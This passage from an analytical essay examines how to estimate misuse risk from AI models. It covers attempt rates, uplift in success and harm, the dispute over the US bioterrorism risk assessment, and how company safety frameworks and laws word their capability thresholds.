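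The team describes the exact numbers as illustrative and advises against using them for decisions, though it thinks they may help defenders set priorities. This advice is right, both because the experts were simulated and because of how the models are built. The models assume that defenders do not respond and that AI safeguards do not work, which pushes the estimates up. They also account for rare, very large losses only indirectly, which could push the estimates down.

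### Updating the estimate with a Bayesian network

Murray and colleagues represent each calculation as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and an arrow runs from one node to another that depends on it. Each node has a probability distribution for every combination of values of the nodes pointing to it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, by Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley (2026), proposes using such networks to set risk thresholds and to monitor how close a model is to crossing one.

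Their case study is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. It covers AI's effect on the realism of messages, the choice of victims, and the automation and volume of attacks, as well as the tools available to defenders. An invented example shows how a network would handle realism. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a gang's AI writes messages of expert quality. Recipients respond to 4% of expert messages and 1% of others, so the expected response rate is 2.5%. If new tests raise the chance of expert quality to 90%, the network's estimate rises to 3.7%.

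It can also be used to work backwards from an outcome to its likely causes, which plain multiplication does not allow. Under the original figures, if a recipient responds to a message, the chance that the message was of expert quality rises from 50% to 80%. An incident report can therefore change the estimate of what attackers' tools can do, along with every quantity that depends on that estimate.

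Networks can also combine opinion with data. Jackson and colleagues describe an approach in which the analyst treats an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations. An expert who expects a 30% success rate, and whose opinion counts for 20 observations, contributes six successes in 20. If investigators later record 40 successes in 80 real attempts, the combined estimate is 46 in 100. The data outweigh the opinion as they accumulate, but a type of attack that has never happened provides no data, so the expert's estimate remains unchanged.

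This flexibility requires the analyst to specify probability distributions for every node. If three arrows lead to a node, each from a quantity with three possible states, that node alone needs 27 distributions. Murray and colleagues keep the work manageable by making each step depend only on the one before and on the AI's benchmark score. Their networks can calculate the chance that a whole attack succeeds, but can't use success at one step to infer success at any other.

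Jackson and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has a data set to validate a threshold for intolerable risk against. They suggest indirect tests, such as comparing the network's structure with known attack patterns or checking whether it would have predicted recent incidents from earlier data. They do not propose a numerical threshold.

### How errors compound

Suppose an analyst gives each of three terms a 90% range whose top is ten times its bottom. Multiplying all the bottoms together and all the tops together gives a range whose top is 1,000 times its bottom. This method assumes that every estimate is wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the errors will partly cancel.

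Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and the variances of independent errors add up. For k lognormal terms, the width of the range therefore grows with the square root of k:

width of the product = 10^√k

| Number of terms | Independent errors | All errors in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 26 | 100 |
| 3 | 54 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 6 | 280 | 1,000,000 |

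If "a factor of ten" means ten times too high or too low, the analyst should square every width in the table. Real cases usually fall between the two columns, because a mistake about, say, terrorists' competence affects several terms at once.

The spread of answers from Righetti's reviewers widened similarly. Their estimates of the number of capable people spanned about one order of magnitude, those of the chance of an epidemic about two, and those of expected deaths about three. One reviewer objected that the process seemed to "compound any errors in estimation".

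The terms don't contribute equally to the uncertainty. For science graduates alone, multiplying Righetti's six ranges gives a 90% range spanning a factor of about 2,900, if the errors are independent and roughly lognormal. Knowing exactly how many graduates could make a virus without AI would reduce this factor to about 1,200. Knowing exactly how often they would try and how many people an epidemic would kill would reduce it to about 100. Trials with novices are still worth running because they show whether a model has changed the risk at all, but they can remove only a small part of the uncertainty about the size of the risk.

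Splitting an event into many steps may also make the overall estimate too low, a tendency Righetti warned his reviewers about as the "multiple-stage fallacy". People hesitate to call any step nearly certain, and they forget that success at one step makes success at the next more likely. Someone who assigns at most 80% to each of ten steps will get at most 11% overall, even if the event is almost sure to happen.

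One way to check the product is to ask people to estimate the final figure directly as well. Righetti asked his reviewers to do this after they had filled in the terms, and most gave a figure fairly close to the product. Respondents to the larger survey by Williams, Righetti and colleagues, who had not seen his model, put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at about 0.3%, rising to about 2% in a comparable AI scenario. Both figures are roughly double his, perhaps partly because they include laboratory accidents. In the worm survey by Halstead and Righetti, the direct estimates were also higher than the product of the terms. Two cases are too few to show whether the products were too low or the direct estimates too high, but a developer who publishes only the product may be choosing the more reassuring method.

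### Deciding when the range straddles the limit

Righetti estimates the harm in his AI scenario at about $100 billion a year, with a range of $10 billion to $1 trillion. A limit of $100 billion falls in the middle of that range. The estimate can still guide a decision, but only if the regulator has decided in advance who must prove what.

Suppose the limit is a 1% yearly chance of an epidemic. Righetti's range runs from 0.15% to 13%, so a developer could not show with 95% confidence that the risk is below the limit, and a regulator could not show with 95% confidence that it is above. The release is therefore blocked if the developer bears the burden of proof and allowed if the regulator does. The same holds for any limit between 0.15% and 13%. A developer that adopts a risk threshold without specifying a confidence level leaves most of the decision open.

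A choice about safeguards may be easier, because it doesn't depend on whether the estimate is above or below a limit. Suppose a filter would prevent half of the added harm. It would save $5 billion a year at the bottom of Righetti's range and $500 billion at the top. If the filter costs $2 billion a year in lost usefulness and staff time, it is worth having anywhere in the range. If it costs $20 billion, it is worth having at the central estimate but not at the bottom, so the decision depends on the average. Righetti similarly recommends targeted measures such as filters and restricted access, and compares the expected deaths with those from other public health problems before suggesting anything more drastic.

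Proponents generally reply to complaints about uncertainty that decision-makers face it whether or not anyone writes it down, and that a capability threshold only leaves their judgement implicit. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing the numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree, which a verbal rating such as "high" does not. Righetti likewise defends his model as a way to open assumptions to debate.

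Because Righetti shows his working, a reader can find that his rate for plots against US presidents is about forty times too high, that he gives three values for one term, and that he uses medians where the comparison needs averages. Nobody could find such mistakes in an unexplained statement that the risk is acceptable. But explicit numbers can also mislead, since people may repeat "$100 billion" without the range. In his own summary, Righetti says that the scenario would meet OpenAI's definition but doesn't mention that the range extends tenfold in each direction.

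Murray and colleagues also point out that aviation and nuclear power took decades to develop their methods by refining early attempts and learning from failures. Estimates of cybercrime risk could improve in the same way, but estimates of epidemic terrorism will improve much more slowly, because a decade without such an event would barely help distinguish a yearly chance of 1% from one of 0.15%.

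## Whether attempts, success and harm can be estimated separately

Multiplying the average of each term gives the right average harm only if the terms are uncorrelated. Attempts at a misuse are probably correlated with the chance of success. As Righetti points out, someone who expects a bioweapon to take a year, with a 1% chance of success, is less likely to begin than someone who expects it to take three months, with a 20% chance. A model that raises the chance of success may therefore also raise the number of people who try. A trial with novices can't measure this increase in attempts, because the researchers recruit the participants and assign their tasks.

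### When attempts and success rise together

Let T be the number of attempts in a year and V the chance that each one succeeds. The analyst is unsure of both. Their covariance measures how far they tend to be high together or low together:

Cov(T,V) = E[(T − E[T]) × (V − E[V])]

E stands for the average. Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, two of which cancel, leaving E[TV] − E[T]E[V]. Rearranged, this is

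E[TV] = E[T]E[V] + Cov(T,V)

An analyst who multiplies the average number of attempts by the average chance of success gets only the first term on the right.

Suppose people are equally likely to make one attempt a year with a 1% chance of success or nine attempts with a 9% chance each. The averages are five attempts and 5%, and their product is 0.25 successes a year. But the low case yields 0.01 successes and the high case 0.81, so the true average is 0.41. The difference of 0.16 is the covariance between the number of attempts and the chance of success. If nine attempts were paired with the 1% chance and one attempt with the 9% chance, the true average would be only 0.09.

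The number of attempts and the success rate can move in opposite directions if attackers are selective. Suppose an attacker's chance of success is 10%, 50% or 90% on different days, equally often. Someone who attacks every day succeeds half the time, while someone who waits for the 90% days attacks a third as often but succeeds 90% of the time. An AI model could make attackers more selective by helping them recognise hopeless plans. If 100 people would try without the model and one would succeed, and 80 of those who would have failed give up after consulting it, the success rate rises from 1% to 5% while the number of successes stays at one.

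In Righetti's bioterrorism model, ability and intent are correlated. He gives biology PhDs ten times the intent of science graduates, partly because they are more aware that such an attack is possible. (Bruce Ivins, the man suspected of sending the 2001 anthrax letters, was an anthrax researcher.) If he had applied one average rate of intent to all 220 million people in the model, his point values without further AI progress would give a 0.18% yearly chance of an attack by someone capable. With separate rates for the three education groups, they give 0.87%. Splitting the population by education captures a large covariance between ability and intent, but it doesn't show how better AI would change intent within each group.

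### The bioterrorism estimate with intent held fixed

In a footnote, Righetti explains that his AI scenario doubles intent in the two less qualified groups because more people might be willing to try if they know that an AI greatly improves their chances. He keeps intent the same for biology PhDs, although he assumes that AI doubles their success in the laboratory.

The table below uses the point values from the original calculation to show how much depends on this. Only intent changes from row to row, and added deaths are calculated from the original average of 2.5 million per epidemic.

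| How intent responds to AI | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Deaths a year added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at its baseline | 0.8% | 16,000 |
| Doubles for the two less qualified groups (Righetti) | 1.4% | 30,000 |
| Doubles for all three groups | 1.6% | 36,000 |
| Rises in proportion to laboratory success | 6.6% | 161,000 |

The baseline chance is 0.17%, so the doubling accounts for nearly half of the risk AI adds. If the same share applied to his published medians, holding intent constant would cut the added harm from about $105 billion a year to about $55 billion, well below his $100 billion comparison figure. A factor of two is a sensible guess, but so is a factor of one, and a developer who wanted a reassuring answer could choose the lower number without contradicting any evidence.

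The last row is probably too pessimistic, since most people who could cause an epidemic would not do so however easy it became. But its rate for science graduates, raised elevenfold to 0.33 tries per million, is only slightly above 0.3, the top of Righetti's baseline range.

In a separate simulation, Righetti also varied intent and laboratory success for science graduates. Total expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when he raised only their laboratory success, to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raised only their intent, to one try per million. Raising both gave more than 100,000. He concludes that assessments that omit such interactions may greatly underestimate the total risk, and that the interactions will be hard to measure.

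### The dispute over the US bioterrorism assessment

Terrorism analysts debated the same problem long before anyone applied the product to AI. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008) that the formula, which RAND had proposed, doesn't adjust for correlations among its terms, and that analysts can't reliably add up the risks it produces or use them to divide a budget for defence. He also thought the three terms were ambiguous.

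Omitting correlations can put risks in the wrong order as well as make an estimate too low. Suppose people try a second type of attack exactly six times a year, with a 5% chance of success each time, which yields 0.30 successes a year. An analyst who multiplies averages will rank it above the attack in the earlier example, which they will estimate at 0.25 successes a year when it actually yields 0.41. A government that protects against the higher-ranked attack will spend its money on the one that yields fewer successes.

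Adding up risks can overstate the total when attacks overlap. If saboteurs could black out the same city by disabling either of two substations, an analyst who adds the two risks may count one blackout twice. Anterola and colleagues add up pathways, which could cause the same error, because a gang with two routes open to it may use only one.

By the time Cox's paper appeared, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had built a much larger calculation of this kind. Its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, completed in 2006, ranked 28 pathogens by risk. Dozens of experts supplied probabilities for factors such as a terrorist's choice of target and pathogen and success in obtaining the pathogen, and computer models estimated the casualties. DHS then asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method.

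The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found that the department's assessment contained mathematical mistakes, models far more detailed than the data could support, and a basic problem in how it treated terrorists' behaviour. On the last point, five of the committee's members wrote in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) that the experts had assigned probabilities to terrorists' decisions as they would to an earthquake or a reactor failure, even though terrorists look for weaknesses and pick the plan that best serves their aims. The committee's draft held that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input", and advised against using the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected it.

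Parnell and colleagues illustrate the problem with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Beforehand, experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda's choosing the World Trade Center as a target and airliners as weapons, and multiplying the two would have made the risk look insignificant. But people who have decided to use airliners will choose targets that suit airliners, so the probability of that target given that weapon is much higher than the probability of the target alone. A small product doesn't by itself discredit the method, because any exactly specified plot should have a small probability, and an analyst who adds up all the plots can still reach a sensible total.

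In its reply to the draft, DHS (2008) said that intelligence analysts had already allowed for terrorists' aims and reasoning in their probabilities. It reported that one committee member had defended this possibility at a meeting. DHS also objected to the proposed replacements because they assumed that terrorists would choose whatever did the most damage. It argued that even the US government, after a decade of modelling, could not always predict the consequences of a biological attack, so terrorists could hardly be expected to know which early choices would maximise them. A realistic model would need data on the consequences terrorists expect, which DHS did not have.

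DHS had also run a simpler decision analysis alongside the main one, and it confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. This is some evidence that the rankings didn't depend entirely on the disputed method, but both analyses could have rested on the same mistaken assumptions about terrorists.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues published a fuller defence in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), calling expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". They argued that every probability depends on what the person stating it knows, whether it concerns a reactor or a terrorist. On this view, an analyst who expects terrorists to react to a new security measure can state different probabilities for when that measure is in place.

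Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Bennett had managed the DHS assessment, and two of his co-authors had advised the department on its reply. On the other side, Parnell chaired the review committee and had been presenting one of the proposed replacements at conferences. Gerald Brown, a specialist in military operations research who had served on the committee, joined Cox in answering the 2010 paper.

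### What the attacker knows

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) considers attackers who know the defender's estimates. Suppose experts rank five attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who has seen the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they look too hard. He picks the middle one, which makes the ranking wrong. Another attacker might trust the experts and try whatever they think is most likely to succeed, and then even a random ranking would come true. Similarly, a developer that publishes a finding of strong uplift could attract people who would not otherwise have thought of using its model.

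Keeping the estimates secret would not solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker choosing between two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts each toll to 200,000. The attacker cares only about succeeding. On these figures he should choose B, so the obvious policy is to protect heavily against B.

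That is correct if he can learn nothing more. But suppose he can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case he uses it. Otherwise he tries A, which has a 30% chance of working. Heavy protection against B now saves 540,000 lives on average (60% of 900,000). Light protection against both saves 576,000, because it also protects people when he uses A.

Expected deaths under each policy depend on what the attacker can find out:

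| What the attacker can learn | Chance of an attack | Chance of a successful attack | Deaths if B is heavily protected | Deaths if both are lightly protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 60% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 100% | 72% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each will work | 72% | 72% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

(In the last row the attacker uses A if both plans would work.)

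Brown and Cox are wrong to say that the defender's risk is lowest in the last case. Their reason is that only in this case does the attacker sometimes decide not to attack. The chance of an attack does fall to 72%, but every attack then succeeds, so successful attacks are more likely than when the attacker knew nothing. An analyst of AI misuse would make the same mistake by estimating how a change affects attempts without asking how it affects success. Even without teaching any new skill, an AI model that reliably predicts which plans will fail would raise this attacker's chance of success from 60% to 72%.

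Their example is less damaging to Ezell and colleagues than it first appears. An analyst who realised that the attacker could test B would put the chance of an attack at 60% for B and 40% for A, and the chance that an attack would succeed if it went ahead at 100% for B and 30% for A. With those four numbers, the ordinary product gives the right answer. The mistake is to treat success rates from before the attacker's research as the success rates of the attacks he will make.

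The harder case is when the analyst doesn't realize what the attacker knows. In a second article, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox reply to the claim that intelligence analysts consider terrorists' knowledge by pointing out that analysts can't account for knowledge they lack. They also cite Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' probabilities for political events tended to be slightly less useful than random guesses. Later forecasting research has been more encouraging, but neither it nor the earlier work tests forecasts of epidemic terrorism.

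Ezell objected that Brown and Cox's toy examples did not show that their methods would work for real terrorism. Brown and Cox answered that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. That is true of the claim that terrorists and reactors call for the same kind of analysis, but one counterexample doesn't refute the more modest claim that the product is useful as a first approximation. That claim depends on how often and how badly the product misleads, and neither side offered a record of past predictions that would settle it.

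### An attacker who switches targets

Another of Brown and Cox's examples concerns what happens after a defence is built. They invent a history of 2,111 attacks of two types:

| Attackers | Type A attacks | Succeeded | Type B attacks | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | 1,000 | 50% | 11 | 91% |
| Ordinary | 100 | 5% | 1,000 | 10% |
| All | 1,100 | 46% | 1,011 | 11% |

The defender has only the bottom row, where type A looks four times as dangerous as type B, so he hardens every type A target. Suppose the same attackers then switch to type B. He would expect 11% of the 2,111 attacks to succeed, or about 230, down from the original 615. But elite attackers succeed at type B 91% of the time and ordinary ones 10% of the time. If those rates hold, about 1,030 attacks will succeed, and the new defence will have raised the total by two thirds.

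Type B is easier for both groups. It looks harder in the combined record only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the type B attempts. The 11% success rate reflects who chose type B in the past, so it can't be used to predict success once different people choose it.

The example doesn't explain why elite attackers would choose type A a thousand times if they know that type B is so much easier. Perhaps type A does more damage. In that case, moving them to type B lowers the harm per success, and the defence might be worthwhile. The elite rate for type B is also estimated from only 11 attacks. If the true rate were 50%, hardening type A would barely change the number of successes.

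Estimates of AI misuse can contain the same error. Murray and colleagues take many of their baseline success rates from historical records, which describe the criminals who used each method at the time. If a model lets amateurs attempt what only skilled gangs used to try, the old success rate will be too high for the amateurs. The old rate will be too low if a new safeguard pushes skilled gangs towards a method that amateurs used to favour.

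The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a way to think about terrorism risk, but rejected their product as an adequate way to calculate it. The review distinguished correlation between the terms from feedback. If the terms are only correlated, analysts can in principle estimate each one conditional on the others and still multiply. Feedbacks, in which a choice that affects one term goes on to change the others, "cannot be represented so simply". Natural hazards have feedbacks too. For example, better levees encourage people to build on a flood plain, so a flood that gets through does more damage. But terrorists, unlike floods, can also seek out the weakest defence.

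### Estimating each term at each level of capability

The simplest fix is to estimate attempts, success and harm together for each level of AI capability and multiply only within a level. In the opening example, a weak model means one attempt a year with a 1% chance of success, and a strong model means nine attempts with a 9% chance each. Multiplying within each case gives 0.01 and 0.81 successes a year. Their average, 0.41, is correct, and the analyst doesn't need to estimate a covariance. Murray and colleagues already do part of this by asking experts how both the number of attackers and their success would change with a model's benchmark results.

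Estimating each term separately at each level of capability removes only the correlation that capability causes. If skilled people are also more willing to attack, attempts and success remain correlated at every level, and the analyst has to separate attackers by skill as well. Three terms at five levels of capability require 15 estimates, or 45 if attackers are split into three groups.

Most of these estimates can't come from experiments. Researchers can measure success on substitute tasks with any model they have, but they can't observe how many people would try with an unreleased model. For fraud, they could compare attempts before and after earlier releases. For epidemic terrorism, every estimate of how intent responds to capability would be an expert's guess. Asking experts for that guess is still better than assuming by default that intent doesn't change, which is also a guess but a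 less visible one.

### Joint models of intent and ability

Righetti suggests that future work could link intent and laboratory success in a formal model. One simple version makes the number of attempts depend on the chance of success:

N = N₀ × (p ÷ p₀)^ε

The subscript 0 marks the values without AI, and ε measures how strongly attempts respond to success. Attempts don't change with success at ε = 0 and rise in proportion to it at ε = 1. Righetti assumes that attempts double when science graduates' laboratory success rises elevenfold, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.3.

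Even a weak response in the number of attempts changes a capability threshold. In the earlier fraud example, the regulator could allow an uplift of 1.5 percentage points if the number of attempts stayed fixed. The limit falls to about 1.1 points if ε is 0.3, and to about 0.7 if ε is 1. The regulator no longer needs to forecast attempts separately for each model, but it needs an estimate of ε to set the limit.

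To estimate ε, researchers need several occasions on which the success rate changed and they could count attempts before and after. Fraud and intrusion might provide these, but defenders' responses can hide the effect. For example, a new tool might raise fraudsters' success rate and lead more of them to try, after which banks tighten their checks until the success rate is back where it started. The yearly records would then show more attempts at the same success rate, and an analyst who fitted the formula to them would miss that higher success caused the rise. Monthly data might reveal it. For a crime that people attempt once in fifty years, a doubling of the attempt rate would take more than a century to detect.

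The formula also assumes that attackers know their chances of success, but people decide whether to try based on the chance they believe they have. DHS raised the same objection about consequences. After a widely reported demonstration, many people might try with a model that gives them little real help. Surveys of offenders or messages on criminal forums could show what fraudsters believe about AI tools, but would-be bioterrorists are too few and too secretive to survey.

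A joint model can also allow for the analyst's own errors moving together. If making a virus is easier than experts suppose, more people may also be willing to try. For two lognormal terms,

E[TV] = E[T]E[V] × exp(ρ × σ_T × σ_V)

where ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of the terms and each σ is the standard deviation of a term's logarithm. Righetti's 90% range for science graduates spans a factor of 100 for intent and 40 for laboratory success. A correlation of 0.5 between the two would raise their average product by a factor of 2.2, more than his doubling of intent does. He left out formal correlations to keep the model easy to follow. A model with three terms needs three correlations and one with six terms needs 15, and few experts could give a well-founded number for any of them.

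### Letting the attacker choose last

Cox's preferred alternative is two-level optimisation, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then picks the defence that leaves the least harm:

choose d to minimise loss(d, a*(d))

Here d is the defence and a*(d) is the attack the attacker prefers once d is in place. One of the three models the 2008 committee proposed adds a third level, where the defender responds to the attack with the resources the earlier spending provided.

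For Brown and Cox's two attack plans, the best defence depends on what the attacker wants. If he can learn nothing more and wants only to succeed, he uses B whatever the defender does. Heavy protection against B is then best, with 60,000 expected deaths against 120,000 for light protection against both plans. If he wants to kill as many people as possible, heavy protection against B leads him to choose A, which would kill 300,000 on average. Light protection against both is then better, with 120,000 expected deaths. The analyst has to supply a motive instead of a probability for each plan, and a mistake about the motive can multiply the expected deaths by five.

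Brown and Cox respond to this kind of uncertainty with robust optimisation. The defender lists every attacker that the evidence allows and picks the defence whose worst result is least bad. In their example, across both motives and all three levels of knowledge, light protection of both plans does better in the worst case. But if the attacker turns out to be ignorant and interested only in success, this choice leads to 60,000 extra expected deaths. As the list of possible attackers grows, the defender accepts more expected deaths to guard against attackers who may not exist.

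These methods need an estimate of success and an estimate of harm for every pairing of a defence with a type of attack. Ten defences and ten types of attack therefore require 200 estimates, and the analyst must also describe the attackers' aims, budgets and beliefs. Some of this information exists for cybercrime, because gangs mostly want money and investigators know roughly what different attacks earn. For epidemic terrorism, the assumption that attackers seek the greatest possible damage conflicts with most of what is known about terrorists.

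Two-level optimisation is therefore most useful for deciding where to put safeguards. A developer could use it to check whether blocking one kind of help would just send criminals to another. But it predicts what an attacker will do once there is one, so its answer is the same whether attackers appear every week or once in a thousand years. The result is a conditional risk, and estimating deaths per year still requires an attempt rate from another source.

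## Thresholds that assume an attempt is made

A developer that can't estimate how often people will attempt a particular misuse can leave out the attempt rate and ask how much its model would help someone who has already decided to try. It then judges the model by the rest of the product, (p₁ − p₀) × h. If the model raises an attacker's chance of success by two percentage points and a success kills 100,000 people, each attempt made with the model's help adds 2,000 expected deaths. That figure is conditional on an attempt, so anyone who compares it directly with a yearly limit is assuming one attempt a year.

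Companies' capability thresholds mostly take this form, though without the numbers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve developers with published policies and lists capability thresholds first among the elements they share. The usual commitment is an "if-then" rule. Anthropic explains that its original policy required the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of capability. The rule applies whether or not anyone is likely to attempt an attack.

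### How four companies word their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, sets "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to explain how the company's practices fit new laws, arranges capabilities in three tiers. OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company still used the "Critical" rating in November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

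The other texts are version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, and version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. All four companies have a threshold for helping less skilled or less well-funded people with biological or chemical weapons:

| Company | What the model would let someone do | Baseline for comparison |
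|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | People with a basic technical background could create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background would get significant help to make or obtain, and use, a weapon with catastrophic potential | None stated |
| Google | Actors with low to medium resources would gain enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
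| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill could succeed at complex chemical or biological work | Existing tools without general-purpose AI |

None of the four states how many percentage points of uplift would cross the line, or how many attempts it assumes.

Google's wording comes closest to a risk threshold, because expected harm, strictly speaking, depends on how likely an attack is. But Google ties the uplift to "reference scenarios" and gives no figure for expected harm, so an evaluator could read the threshold as harm per year or as harm if somebody carries out the scenario. Google considers the attempt rate later, when it decides which safeguards a model needs. Its assessors may look at past misuse, and if the data suggest that few people will try, the safeguards "would not have to be so strong". The threshold compares the model with a world without generative AI, but when judging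 safeguards Google may instead compare it with rival models already on the market. If an equally capable rival has weaker safeguards, Google can conclude that its own release adds little risk.

Anthropic's standard for safeguards is also about likelihood. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. Suppose one user in ten million would attempt an attack, and the model raises that person's chance of success from 1% to 3%. The chance that a randomly chosen user causes a catastrophe then rises from one in a billion to three in a billion. This increase is threefold in relative terms but negligible in absolute terms, and Anthropic doesn't define which measure determines whether it is significant. Its threshold for novel weapons is more specific about capability. A model crosses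 it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a scarce specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds, to build a weapon that could do as much damage as COVID-19.

Meta rates a model "High" if its release could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. It rates a model "Critical" if the model could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta can't reduce the risk by other means, or if further development of the model could itself contribute to one. Meta includes only outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, new compared with what people can do without AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It counts an outcome as "plausible" if someone can identify a causal pathway and simulate it, so an attack could qualify even if nobody has wanted to carry it out in fifty years. The Decoder reports a similar list of criteria for OpenAI's framework.

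Thresholds for cyber attacks are harder to separate from the number of attempts. OpenAI's second cyber tier includes models that automate existing attacks and increase their volume, and one of Meta's scenarios involves scams run through tens of thousands of automatically managed accounts. In both cases, a developer can test part of the attempt rate, the number of tries per actor, as a capability. Anthropic similarly judges uplift in real misuse cases by speed, scale and depth, although none of the four capability thresholds in its policy is specific to cyber attacks. A test of scale can show that one criminal could now run 1,000 scams a day instead of ten, but not how many criminals will do so.

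### Likelihood and severity in the law

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Companies can show compliance with the act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models by signing a Code of Practice, which commits them to estimate both quantities for each systemic risk. These estimates may be qualitative, such as "unlikely" combined with "high impact". Signatories must also define risk tiers in terms of what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk. A company can therefore satisfy the Code without stating an attempt rate.

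OpenAI, for example, states in its governance framework that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from CBRN weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control. But it expresses its thresholds as capabilities and publishes no probabilities alongside them. METR (2025) also organised its sample framework, based mainly on the Code, around risk tiers.

California's SB 53 quantifies severity but not likelihood. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to identify models with capabilities that could pose such a risk. Because the harm must come from a single incident, the definition leaves out common crimes, however large their total harm. If a model helped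 criminals commit 2,000 frauds at $1 million each, the victims would lose $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near $1 billion.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version set the threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and prohibited releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. A court or regulator could consider the attempt rate when deciding what is unreasonable, but the act gave no figure. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

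All these laws express the acceptable likelihood in words such as "material" or "unreasonable" rather than as a number. The figures of 50 people, 100 people and $1 billion describe h, as does OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so they can't serve as a limit on expected harm per year.

### What the companies leave undefined

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), published in December 2025 by the research organisation SaferAI, assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, meaning the greatest risk it will accept, expressed as probability and severity. The thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 75% on risk governance but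 only 28% on risk analysis and evaluation, so companies could greatly improve their governance by imitating each other, but not their risk tolerances.

The scores partly reflect SaferAI's own view of good risk management. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from an earlier framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the assessment. A company would lose marks for deliberately choosing capability thresholds over numerical risk limits. But Stelling and colleagues also looked for measurable qualitative conditions, and the companies did poorly on those too. Anthropic and Google have since revised their frameworks, and neither has added a numerical limit on likelihood.

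Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without an explicit risk tolerance still sets one through the safeguards it chooses, and that outsiders then find it hard to examine the tolerance or notice when it weakens. SB 53 may give companies a reason to leave their tolerance unstated, because a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework. A promise to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below one in 10,000 would give a regulator something definite to enforce, unlike a promise to keep the risk "acceptable".

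### Reasons to leave the attempt rate out

When a test of a model's capabilities is inconclusive, developers can run another. OpenAI first reported in a post that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. By 1 September 2026 it had run more evaluations, and in *Path to Astra* it concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. No test of the model could have shown how many people would use it to attack those systems.

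Capability tests are not always conclusive either. The blogger thezvi notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's own summary for the model could not rule out that it had crossed several of the company's thresholds. But when in doubt, a developer can treat a threshold as crossed, as OpenAI says it has done with earlier models. The drawback is that some safeguards will be unnecessary. There is no equally simple cautious assumption for the attempt rate, since one attempt a year and 100 attempts a year might both be called cautious.

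A more troubling problem is that a low enough attempt rate can excuse any uplift. Suppose the limit is 100 expected deaths a year and a success would kill 100,000 people. A developer who assumes one attempt every 1,000 years can release a model that takes the chance of success from zero to 100%, because

0.001 × 1 × 100,000 = 100

The public record could not refute the developer's assumed attempt rate, because thirty years without an attempt barely distinguish it from a rate of one attempt in 100 years. At one attempt in 100 years, the model would add 1,000 expected deaths a year. A capability threshold prevents a developer from passing a model by assuming that attempts are rare, because a model that guarantees success would fail the threshold whatever the developer believed about terrorists.

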